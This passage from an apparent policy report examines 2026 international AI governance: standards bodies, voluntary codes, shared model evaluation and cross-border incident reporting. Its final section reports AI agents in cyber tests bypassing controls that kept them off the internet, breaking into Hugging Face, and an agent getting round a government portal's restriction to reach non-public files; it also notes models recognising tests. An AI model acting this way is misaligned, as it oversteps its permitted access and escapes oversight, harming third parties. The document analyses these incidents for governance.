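Twenty-five governments would find it harder than four to agree on how to split the cost, and each would hope to be among the seven that paid nothing. The accession of France, Britain and Japan in November may therefore have mattered more than the next dozen signatures on the Call, provided these larger states expect larger benefits.

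The calculation treats the total danger as the sum of the dangers from each developer. If most of the danger comes from whichever developer is least careful, testing Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth much less than 40 to the coalition, and possibly less than the body costs. The coalition could still make testing worthwhile by bringing in the missing developers, as Macron's market condition is meant to do, but coercing Google and Moonshot would take far more than 30 units of money and a few expert staff.

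The willing states are not a k-group for safeguards on every dangerous model or for reports of incidents inside American and Chinese laboratories. Only the developers and their two governments can provide these, however much money the willing states raise.

Even if the coalition could be a k-group, it had not acted like one by early December 2026. Snidal's argument is about states that pay, and neither declaration specifies which government will pay for what. The governments that come closest to paying are those that already run an evaluation institute for their own reasons and let others use the results.

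## How far common AI safety standards exist

A testing standard costs far less to provide than an evaluation institute, because most of the experts who write it are still paid by their employers. American and Chinese experts have worked together on AI standards for years in the joint ISO and IEC committee that is developing Singapore's specification. The other common rules for frontier AI come from company pledges, the G7, the European Union and China. The three leading American developers have also been planning their own standards body.

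### From proposal to published standard

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, one for each country. Some are government agencies, but the American member of ISO, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private organisation. A proposal for a new International Standard goes through six stages under the ISO/IEC (2026) rulebook, which took effect on 5 October.

| Stage | What happens | Time for votes or comments | What it takes to move on |
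|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, or another body with the right to do so, proposes a project | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees | Two-thirds of members voting, and at least five members that name experts |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | No fixed time | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
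| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the committee's members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text, unless the enquiry led to no technical changes | 6 weeks | The same majorities as at enquiry |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks | – |

Votes, comments and publication would take about 44 weeks even if every draft passed at the first attempt, and the experts also need time to write the drafts. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year. Under the previous rules (ISO/IEC, 2023), the AI committee chose between tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months. ISO (2026) told its members that the single limit was stricter.

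Large and small countries have equal votes. If 25 national bodies vote on an enquiry draft, seven votes against will block it, so neither the United States nor China could stop a standard alone. European countries could if they voted together. Ten of the 25 voting members listed for the May 2026 meeting of JTC 1, the AI committee's parent, are EU countries (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). The chair may matter more than any single vote, because the chair judges whether members have reached consensus, which does not have to be unanimous.

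When a subject is still developing, a committee can publish a Technical Specification, which has a shorter approval process than an International Standard. It requires a proposal ballot, a working draft and an eight-week ballot, with a two-thirds majority in each ballot. Competing Technical Specifications are allowed as long as they do not conflict with an existing International Standard. The American and Chinese sides could therefore each publish a testing method through the same committee, but each would have to persuade many countries outside its own camp to reach two-thirds of the votes.

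### What the AI committee has produced

ISO and IEC set up their AI committee, JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. ANSI runs the committee's secretariat, and ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD and several UN agencies among the organisations that may comment but not vote. The committee had published 6 standards by December 2020 and 45 by April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a page by iTeh Standards, a company that sells standards. More than 250 experts attended the committee's April meeting in Singapore, its first in South-East Asia.

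Progress on Singapore's specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, has been slow. The ballot on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), and a year later ISO still listed the project at the working-draft stage. An earlier part of the series, an overview of AI testing, took about five months to go from final ballot to publication. The ballot opened on 9 June 2025 and closed on 4 August (ISO/IEC, 2025), and ISO and IEC published the document on 3 November, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025* (2025). At that pace, if the working group had sent out a final draft of Singapore's specification at the start of December 2026, ISO and IEC would publish it in about May 2027. If the new limit runs from mid-2025, the project has until about mid-2028, and as a Technical Specification it cannot get the extension.

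The committee's vocabulary has the same problem. ISO/IEC 22989, its standard on AI terms, came out in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Europe has adopted the standard, and iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023/oprA1:2025* (2025) gives March 2027 as the publication date for the European version of an amendment on generative AI. By then, evaluators will have worked for more than four years without agreed ISO terms for the systems they mostly test, though they can use other texts in the meantime, such as the NAAIMES guide.

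Those who bring finished work to the committee have an advantage, as Mattli and Büthe's account of standard-setting would predict. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, is helping to write Singapore's specification, and says the published part of the series on verification already cites its benchmarks as examples.

ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage AI, is probably the committee's standard that companies use most. China has adopted it as a national standard, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft hold certificates under it. Eswatini plans to draw on it at a new safety centre, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*. European standards bodies decided that the standard did not cover what EU law requires and are writing their own.

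ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company is run and sets no limit on what a model may do, so a certified company can still release a dangerous model. Standards carry more weight when a law or a customer requires them, and ISO and IEC remind those voting on a draft standard that national regulations may later cite it.

### The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each also agreed to publish a framework explaining its approach by the Paris summit in February 2025.

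The signatories include most of the leading American developers, Mistral from France, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. By late 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve published frameworks, none of them Chinese.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so the commitments did not prompt those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere all published theirs in the first days of February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. That timing is fairly good evidence that the pledge led companies to publish frameworks, though there is much less evidence that it led any of them to hold back a model.

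The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has invited companies to report how they follow it, and twenty organisations answered in the first round. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also many that do not build frontier models, such as the Japanese retailer Rakuten. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not report. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, so a company can take part by describing what it already does. The reports let outsiders compare companies' practices, but they do more to create a shared vocabulary than to improve safety.

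### The European code and the late European standards

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice differs from both because a law backs it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they do. It covers models that could pose large-scale risks, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. About two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no large Chinese developer signed.

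A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It is too early to say how much the code has changed what developers do, because the fines are new and several signatories already did much of what it asks. Still, the code is the only one of these texts that gives a developer a large financial reason to comply.

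The EU has done worse with detailed technical standards. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline, and the missing standards were a main reason the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those rules. The delay counts against the view that great powers cause most of the difficulty in setting standards, since 27 countries with shared laws, a common market and a budget for the work were also late.

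### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, comes from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It began in September 2024 as a list of risks and measures to address them. The second version, a year later, graded risks by severity and gave more attention to loss of human control and the misuse of open models. Much of this would look familiar to a European or American evaluator. But the framework is guidance, and no other government has adopted it.

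Chinese developers face stricter rules on content. Since August 2023 a company has had to pass a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. No American federal law requires a model to pass a test before release. But many of the Chinese questions concern politics, so other countries would have little use for the results. The test illustrates Anomaly's point that governments cannot share a public good when they disagree about what counts as a benefit.

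### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

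The planned tasks closely match gaps in the existing texts. The authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. It would also define how companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice, which the Seoul text left to each signatory. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had too few resources to do the testing alone.

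The companies had wanted federal oversight, as in the plan Demis Hassabis published in July. The White House drafted an order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. Officials then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry first. Meta and many developers of open models would not face evaluation at first, but could later if their models became capable enough. The authority would write the benchmarks for deciding this, and some in the industry fear it could use them to keep competitors out.

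The planned authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to that body, so expulsion can end a firm's business. An AI developer, by contrast, could leave a voluntary authority, and Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan did not set out any enforcement powers.

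Within a week of the report, Trump's accord partly overtook the plan, because its signatories, including Meta and Nvidia, also promised to set standards together. But the accord left the choice of auditors open, so the authority could still fill that gap. In early December, a few months before its intended launch date, the authority still appeared to be only a plan.

### When a developer must test a model

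The Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima code and the EU code all cover when tests should take place, so comparing them on this point shows how closely they agree.

| | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima code | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| During development | Before and during training "as appropriate" | At several checkpoints | Lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as a given amount of training |
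| Before release | Yes | Yes | Full assessment before the model goes on the EU market |
| After release | Assessment throughout the model's life | Monitoring for flaws and misuse | A new report, normally at least every six months, on a company's most capable models |
| Outside testers | As appropriate | Recommended alongside the company's own | Required, with exceptions |
| Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | The company | The company | The company, which must justify its decision to the Commission |

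All three require tests before release, so a common rule of a kind already exists. But none sets a minimum length for the tests or a common pass mark for dangerous abilities. A developer can run the tests while it prepares the launch and lose no time. The Seoul and EU texts call for a company to stop if the risk is unacceptable, but the company writes the criteria for what is unacceptable.

A fixed waiting period would use up more of a developer's lead. If only American developers waited 30 days, the longest period Hassabis suggested, they would lose about 15 per cent of the 6.5-month lead over China that the Institute for Progress estimated. A company may be only weeks ahead of another American developer and could lose its whole lead.

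Tests due just before release may also come too late. They would not prevent something like the Hugging Face incident in July, which happened during testing. The EU code's earlier trigger points come closest to dealing with this, but companies choose those points and run lighter tests there.

### Agreement on terms, disagreement on speed

The same three tests that distinguish existence, participation and conduct give quite different results for the six sources of rules.

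| Source | Does a text exist? | Do the United States, China and the EU all use it? | Does it change what developers do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standards | Yes, 45 by April 2026; testing generative AI still in draft | All three help write them, but Europe departs from some | Little, unless a law or customer demands them |
| Seoul commitments | Yes | Companies from all three signed; no Chinese framework by late 2025 | Several companies published frameworks because of them |
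| Hiroshima code | Yes | Not China | Some disclosure |
| EU code | Yes; European technical standards late | American and European companies, but no large Chinese one | Probably the most, because of the fines |
| China's framework | Yes | Only China | Little by itself; China's binding rules on content do |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | No | Three American companies | Not yet |

The record on vocabulary and test formats favours the view that provision depends on the kind of good. Two rivals that joined neither of the autumn's declarations on AI control still send experts to the same committee, and neither pays or threatens the other to keep it there. The work does not depend on a leading state, and Singapore, a small state, proposed the main specification on testing. This conclusion is tentative because the committee has not finished that specification, and countries may not use the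 same formats once they have them. Europe has a separate management standard, which shows that even allies can prefer their own version.

No text with rules that slow developers down has the support of all three powers. China tests mainly for content, the EU has a law with fines, and the United States relies on voluntary promises. This split fits the rivalry view, but rivalry between blocs cannot be the whole explanation, because American allies are writing separate rules too. On 10 November Australia announced that it would make independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting compulsory for frontier developers operating there, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A simpler reason is that any government can bind the companies that want to sell in its market without waiting for a common text.

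This partly supports Gilpin's idea that provision depends on the power to make others comply, although the power here belongs to the EU, which does not lead the world in computing or models. It offers less support to the small-group view. The countries and companies behind the Paris Declaration promised a common evaluation framework, but they cannot penalise developers, only ask them to slow down. The EU's fines apply only to developers that sell in Europe, so a Chinese company that sells only at home, or an American one that uses its most capable model only internally, can largely avoid them.

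## How far evaluation of AI models is shared between countries

Existing rules for frontier AI leave most of the testing to the companies that build the models. A government that wants to check their results needs its own experts and computers, and access to the model. Ten governments have linked their testing institutes through NAAIMES, where the institutes compare methods and have tested some models together. Each institute still depends on its own funding and its own agreements with developers.

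### Testing the same model in different countries

The institutes launched the network, first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Six months earlier, most of their governments had promised at the Seoul summit to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The network's founding statement (2024) describes a "forum" for research, testing and guidance that would also involve countries at every level of development. Members "plan" to share research and the results of their national tests "as appropriate", so each institute decides what to share.

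The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, by each running it on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their scores on school mathematics problems at first differed by more than 5 percentage points. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

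On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the American team measured the model at 82.7 out of 100, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. The gap could not simply be corrected, because none of these scores is wrong. The American score is closer to what the model can do with careful instructions, and the British score is closer to what it does with basic ones. If the test had measured a dangerous ability and the limit had been 80, only the American team would have found the model over the limit.

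In the second exercise, in February 2025, members tested whether safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts and Singapore ran two open models in ten languages. Safeguards were mostly weaker in the other languages than in English, but by no more than about 10 to 15 per cent. Literal translation made poor tests, because a prompt has to make sense in the culture as well as the language.

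The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest and tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks that could tempt an agent into leaking sensitive information or helping with fraud, and separate tests of hacking skills. Even with the best combinations of model and risk, agents behaved safely in only about 60 to 70 per cent of tasks. The equivalent figure for ordinary conversation in the previous exercise was about 99 per cent, though the models and topics differed.

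The agent tests also showed that the measuring tools were unreliable. Members used two other AI models to grade the agents, and these disagreed with human graders in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. In most languages they were too lenient. In the hacking tests, agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so a low score could be the result of a broken test rather than a harmless model.

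| Exercise | What members tested | Led by | Other members known to have run models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open model's mathematics, reading and languages | United States, Britain, Singapore | None |
| February 2025 | Two open models' safeguards in ten languages | Singapore | Australia, Japan |
| July 2025 | Agents' handling of data, fraud and cyberattacks | Singapore, Britain | Australia, France, South Korea, EU |

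*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to work out what each institute contributed to three joint exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but the reports do not show it running a model in any of the three. They do not show Canada running one either, so lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

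Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise by the whole network after July 2025, but smaller groups have continued the work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested agents' handling of information in 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

### What members have agreed

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the network, dropping the word "safety" as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to the pace of AI development and announces Britain's new role as coordinator.

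UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that members published in February 2026. Evaluators should begin with a clear objective, document their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and estimate a model's performance realistically. They should also check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the findings are, explain the main findings to non-specialists, and take account of different languages and cultures. Most scientists would already accept these points, but they are useful to a government that has never commissioned an evaluation, because it can hold a contractor to them.

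Members left five questions open:

- whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm
- what to test first when money is short
- which details to keep secret
- how flexible a standard report should be
- how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it

Neither list specifies which evaluation results should lead a developer to withhold a model, so members could agree on everything in both lists and still disagree about whether any given model should be released.

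NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (July 2026) turns some of this into instructions for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It builds on a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISSI. In the guide, members distinguish two kinds of comparability, a distinction that would have explained the gap in the reading test. Evaluators should always grade different models' answers in the same way, but they may vary the instructions they give each model to find out the most it can do. They should also check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement.

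The guide does not cover red teaming, AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. After a year of control incidents, these are the subjects that matter most. AISI expects members to take up agents next.

### What the network does without

NAAIMES was founded on a statement of intentions by institutes and government offices, not a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it and members can leave without breaking any rule. Neither that statement nor the announcement of the new name provides for a common budget or a permanent secretariat. Britain's institute coordinates the network, and each member pays for its own part. By comparison, the telegraph union had a small permanent bureau within three years of its founding.

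Members also have no right to test one another's models. The first two exercises used models that Meta, Mistral and Google had already released for anyone to download, and the third used a mixture of open and closed models.

China is not a member, and the American description of the network makes an invitation unlikely. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISSI's predecessor with founding the network. It states that the centre takes part partly to "counter authoritarian influence" and will "advocate for U.S. interests" there. American support has been uneven. The United States did not join the third exercise, but according to Australia's Department of Industry it sent a representative to the directors' meeting in Vancouver that month, and it hosted the San Diego meeting in December.

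### The institutes behind the network

Britain spends far more on its institute, AISI, than the United States spends on CAISI. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts AISI's yearly budget at almost $90 million and CAISI's at $15 million. The British figure is probably a conversion of the £66 million a year that AISI has reported as its funding. The American figure matches a calculation by the Institute for Progress, which added the $10 million that Congress provided for 2026 to half of a two-year, $10 million loan.

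Other accounts differ mainly in whether they count the loan. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* leaves it out and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts it and finds that AISI has almost six times CAISI's money and more than three times its staff. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical expert at about $350,000 a year. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 43 experts and leave nothing for computers.

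Congress has given the American centre 10 million dollars a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The administration requested 27 million for 2027. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to give the centre a legal basis, thinks it will eventually need closer to 100 million a year.

Politics has probably limited CAISSI's usefulness to other countries more than money has. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISSI's new director after four days. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials told CAISSI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models. In November it still had no permanent head, and according to AP, officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

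The centre kept testing throughout. By May it had agreements with every major American developer and had finished more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In the autumn the American government was still learning from these tests, but other countries no longer received much of what it learned.

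China has no single counterpart to either institute. Lee and Hedlin write that several agencies share oversight, including the Cyberspace Administration and the ministries for industry and for science. The Cyberspace Administration has recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control, and officials have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But some agencies lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models.

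The China AI Safety and Development Association, which universities and state-backed laboratories formed in 2025, represents Chinese experts in talks abroad. It is a network of existing bodies and has no power to make companies submit to tests. Even if the United States agreed to let China into NAAIMES, it would be unclear which Chinese body to invite.

### Access to an unreleased model

Developers usually give testers access to unreleased models voluntarily. The first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covered testing before and after release and were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Britain's institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. An executive order of June 2026 lets the American government examine the most advanced models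 for up to 30 days before release, but the order describes participation as voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

In a typical evaluation, the developer gives the institute's staff a private connection for sending the model questions and tasks. The staff run automated tests, try to get round the model's safeguards, and report what they find to the developer in confidence. The developer then decides what to fix, whether to delay the release and how much to publish. Testers with this "black-box" access see only the model's inputs and outputs. Adan and colleagues cite research that finds this access insufficient for many rigorous audits, which would need a view of the model's internal workings.

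An agreement of this kind covers only the institute that signed it, and even a developer that wants thorough testing has good reason to sign far fewer than ten. Suppose each institute independently has a 50 per cent chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw and a 2 per cent chance of leaking something valuable. Four institutes would find the flaw about 94 per cent of the time. A fifth would add about 3 percentage points, and a tenth only about 0.1. The chance of a leak would rise from 2 per cent with one institute to 18 per cent with ten. Real institutes use similar methods, so the later ones would add even less.

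The developer's home government may object as well. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities judged them secure. Anthropic did not share the latest version of Mythos, its most capable model, and gave the institute no explanation. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute would have early access. Narayan had lobbied for the change. Asked how long it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

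Britain lost access for a time even though it is a close American ally with the best-funded testing institute in the world, so smaller members of the network could expect less. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had argued in the summer that unpredictable American policy was a barrier to monitoring and sharing information internationally. October's reversal helps Britain but also supports that argument, because Washington had changed its policy twice in a few months.

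The European Union has firmer rights. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses. But this power covers only models on the European market. It does little for anyone who wants to test a model before release, and it gives countries such as Kenya and Japan no access.

### British tests of American and Chinese models

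When an institute does get access, users everywhere can benefit if developers fix the flaws it finds. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI, which British taxpayers fund, and none found by its American counterpart.

Readers of these documents learn only what the developer chose to include. But an institute can download an open model and test it without permission. American and British institutes jointly assessed how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 carries out cyberattacks, without needing cooperation from Beijing or Moonshot, and their findings are useful to any government deciding how worried to be about the model. AISI can therefore tell other countries more about open Chinese models than about closed American ones, although the most capable models are American and closed.

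### Two summaries of the evidence

Governments also share the cost of summarising research, and Britain has again paid for much of the work. It funds the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and about a hundred experts write it with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries, including China, and several international organisations. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second, which the United States declined to back, in February 2026. The second edition found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes it harder for any institute to trust a good result.

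The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider mandate and a broader membership. The General Assembly created the panel without a vote, but appointed its 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, presents the panel as a source of evidence that governments at the dialogue could turn into policy.

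The resolution that created the panel asked the UN Secretariat to support it from existing resources, so UN members pay for it through their ordinary contributions. The United States opposes the panel but is due to pay the most towards it, because its contribution is the largest. An opponent hardly ever pays the most in arrangements that governments join one by one. The drawback of this funding method is that the panel has to compete for money with everything else the UN does.

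The UN panel and the British-funded report summarise much the same research. This looks wasteful, since one good summary can serve many governments, but governments also need to trust a summary before they act on it. Countries that had no part in the Bletchley summit may accept a finding more readily from a panel appointed by the General Assembly than from experts working with a British secretariat. Finlay would like the panel, the report and the network's institutes to work more closely together. Neither the panel nor the report's experts test models, so both depend on what developers and institutes publish.

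### Who supplies the knowledge and who controls the models

Evaluation methods have been much like a best-shot good, in that losing one contributor did limited damage as long as another capable one remained. When the United States stayed out of the third joint exercise, the other members still held the largest one yet. When CAISI stopped publishing, AISI kept finding flaws in American models. The United States had not stopped contributing altogether, however, since the network's guide builds on NIST's draft.

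The theory that the institutes doing the work would neglect harms that fall mainly on other countries was only partly right. Singapore ran tests in Farsi and Kiswahili, which few people there speak. But the automatic judges worked worst in some of the languages whose speakers had the least influence over the tools.

Adan and colleagues conclude from this that a country without computing power, model access and control over the scoring cannot decide for itself what counts as a harm, or repeat a test when a new model comes out. That conclusion conflicts with the best-shot view, in which one good method is enough for everyone, so Kenya has no need to run models itself and can reasonably specialise in writing tasks. They want every participant in a joint exercise to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part, which would cost more than leaving the work to Singapore and Britain.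 The extra cost seems justified for local harms such as phishing in Kiswahili, which a foreign institute may never think to test. It is harder to justify for biological weapons, where the dangers are much the same everywhere and each additional institute adds a risk of leaks.

Access to unreleased models is a club good, meaning that members share it and outsiders can be excluded. Losing the United States as a participant did serious damage, because no other member could supply a substitute when the US government told companies to withhold their models in September.

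Britain and the United States each hold part of the leading role. Britain pays for testing, coordinates the network and publishes, rather like the large state in world A that builds the evaluation body for its own benefit. Narayan justified early access by citing national security, saying that he wanted Britain to be among the hardest countries to attack with AI. But the body in world A needed only money, whereas real evaluators also need access to models, which the United States controls. The United States spends a sixth as much as Britain on testing and has not used its control of access to organise other countries.

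## How far AI incidents are reported across borders

As with tests of unreleased models, companies hold the information about incidents, and few foreign governments can demand it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into the computers of another company and a foreign government. How those two victims learned the facts is the best evidence so far of how incident reporting works in practice.

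### Two break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents in a closed environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, attacked the company's own research systems and then broke into those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They did this while trying to solve the test, though nobody had told them to leave the test environment. An unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

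Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, dates the agents' activity inside Hugging Face to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed it on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and published an account of it, without knowing who was responsible. Its co-founder, Clement Delangue, suspected a leading AI developer because the attack was so sophisticated, according to Henrys, in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*. The main thing Hugging Face learned from OpenAI was therefore who was responsible.

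OpenAI found the Australian break-in later, although it happened earlier. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test when a government statistics portal refused some of its requests. The agent got round the restriction and reached non-public files, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

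| | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in began | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI noticed | 19 July, 8 days later | 11 August, 54 days later |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July, 1 day later | 10 September, 30 days later |
| Had the victim already noticed? | Yes | No |

In Australia, OpenAI wrote to a mailbox that security researchers use to report possible weaknesses. The agency that runs the portal took another five days to alert the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles the country's cyber defence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 23 September and said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion.

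No law clearly obliged OpenAI to tell either victim. The United States has no such federal duty, and California decided that the Hugging Face incident fell below its threshold. Data-breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a break-in, which it cannot do if it has not noticed.

OpenAI was quick to report an incident the victim already knew about and slow to report the Australian break-in, which nobody had noticed. The difference looks bad, but two cases do not establish a pattern. The break-in came to light in a review of old records, and OpenAI may have needed time to work out what its agent had done. It also chose to report the break-in when it could have said nothing.

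### Why developers and states hold back

An incident report can become evidence in a lawsuit or frighten customers, and a full account shows competitors what an unreleased model can do. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed that it had an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the weakness that let the agents out remains unfixed elsewhere, describing it also helps attackers.

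Governments have similar reasons to keep quiet. A state that warns a rival about an escaped agent reveals how capable its laboratories are and how poorly they contain their models. A state that reports being a victim reveals which of its defences failed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer would lose 10 through lawsuits, bad press and lost secrets if it reported an incident. If it stayed silent, there would be a 30 per cent chance that somebody else would expose the incident, and the developer would then lose 25. The average loss from silence is 7.5, which is less than 10, so the developer does not report the incident.

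| Arrangement | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7.5 | Stay silent |
| Reports stay confidential, which cuts their cost to 6 | 6 | 7.5 | Report |
| Companies that report receive others' reports, worth 3 | 7 | 7.5 | Report |
| The law adds a fine of 15 for concealment | 10 | 12 | Report |

Confidentiality, shared reports or a fine would each be enough here, but only because outsiders have a fair chance of finding out about an incident. If that chance were 10 per cent, the expected loss from staying silent would be 2.5. Confidentiality and shared reports together would reduce the loss from reporting only to 3, and a fine would have to reach 75 to make reporting worthwhile. Incidents that never leave a laboratory are the hardest for outsiders to discover, and they are also the ones other developers could learn from before anyone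 was hurt.

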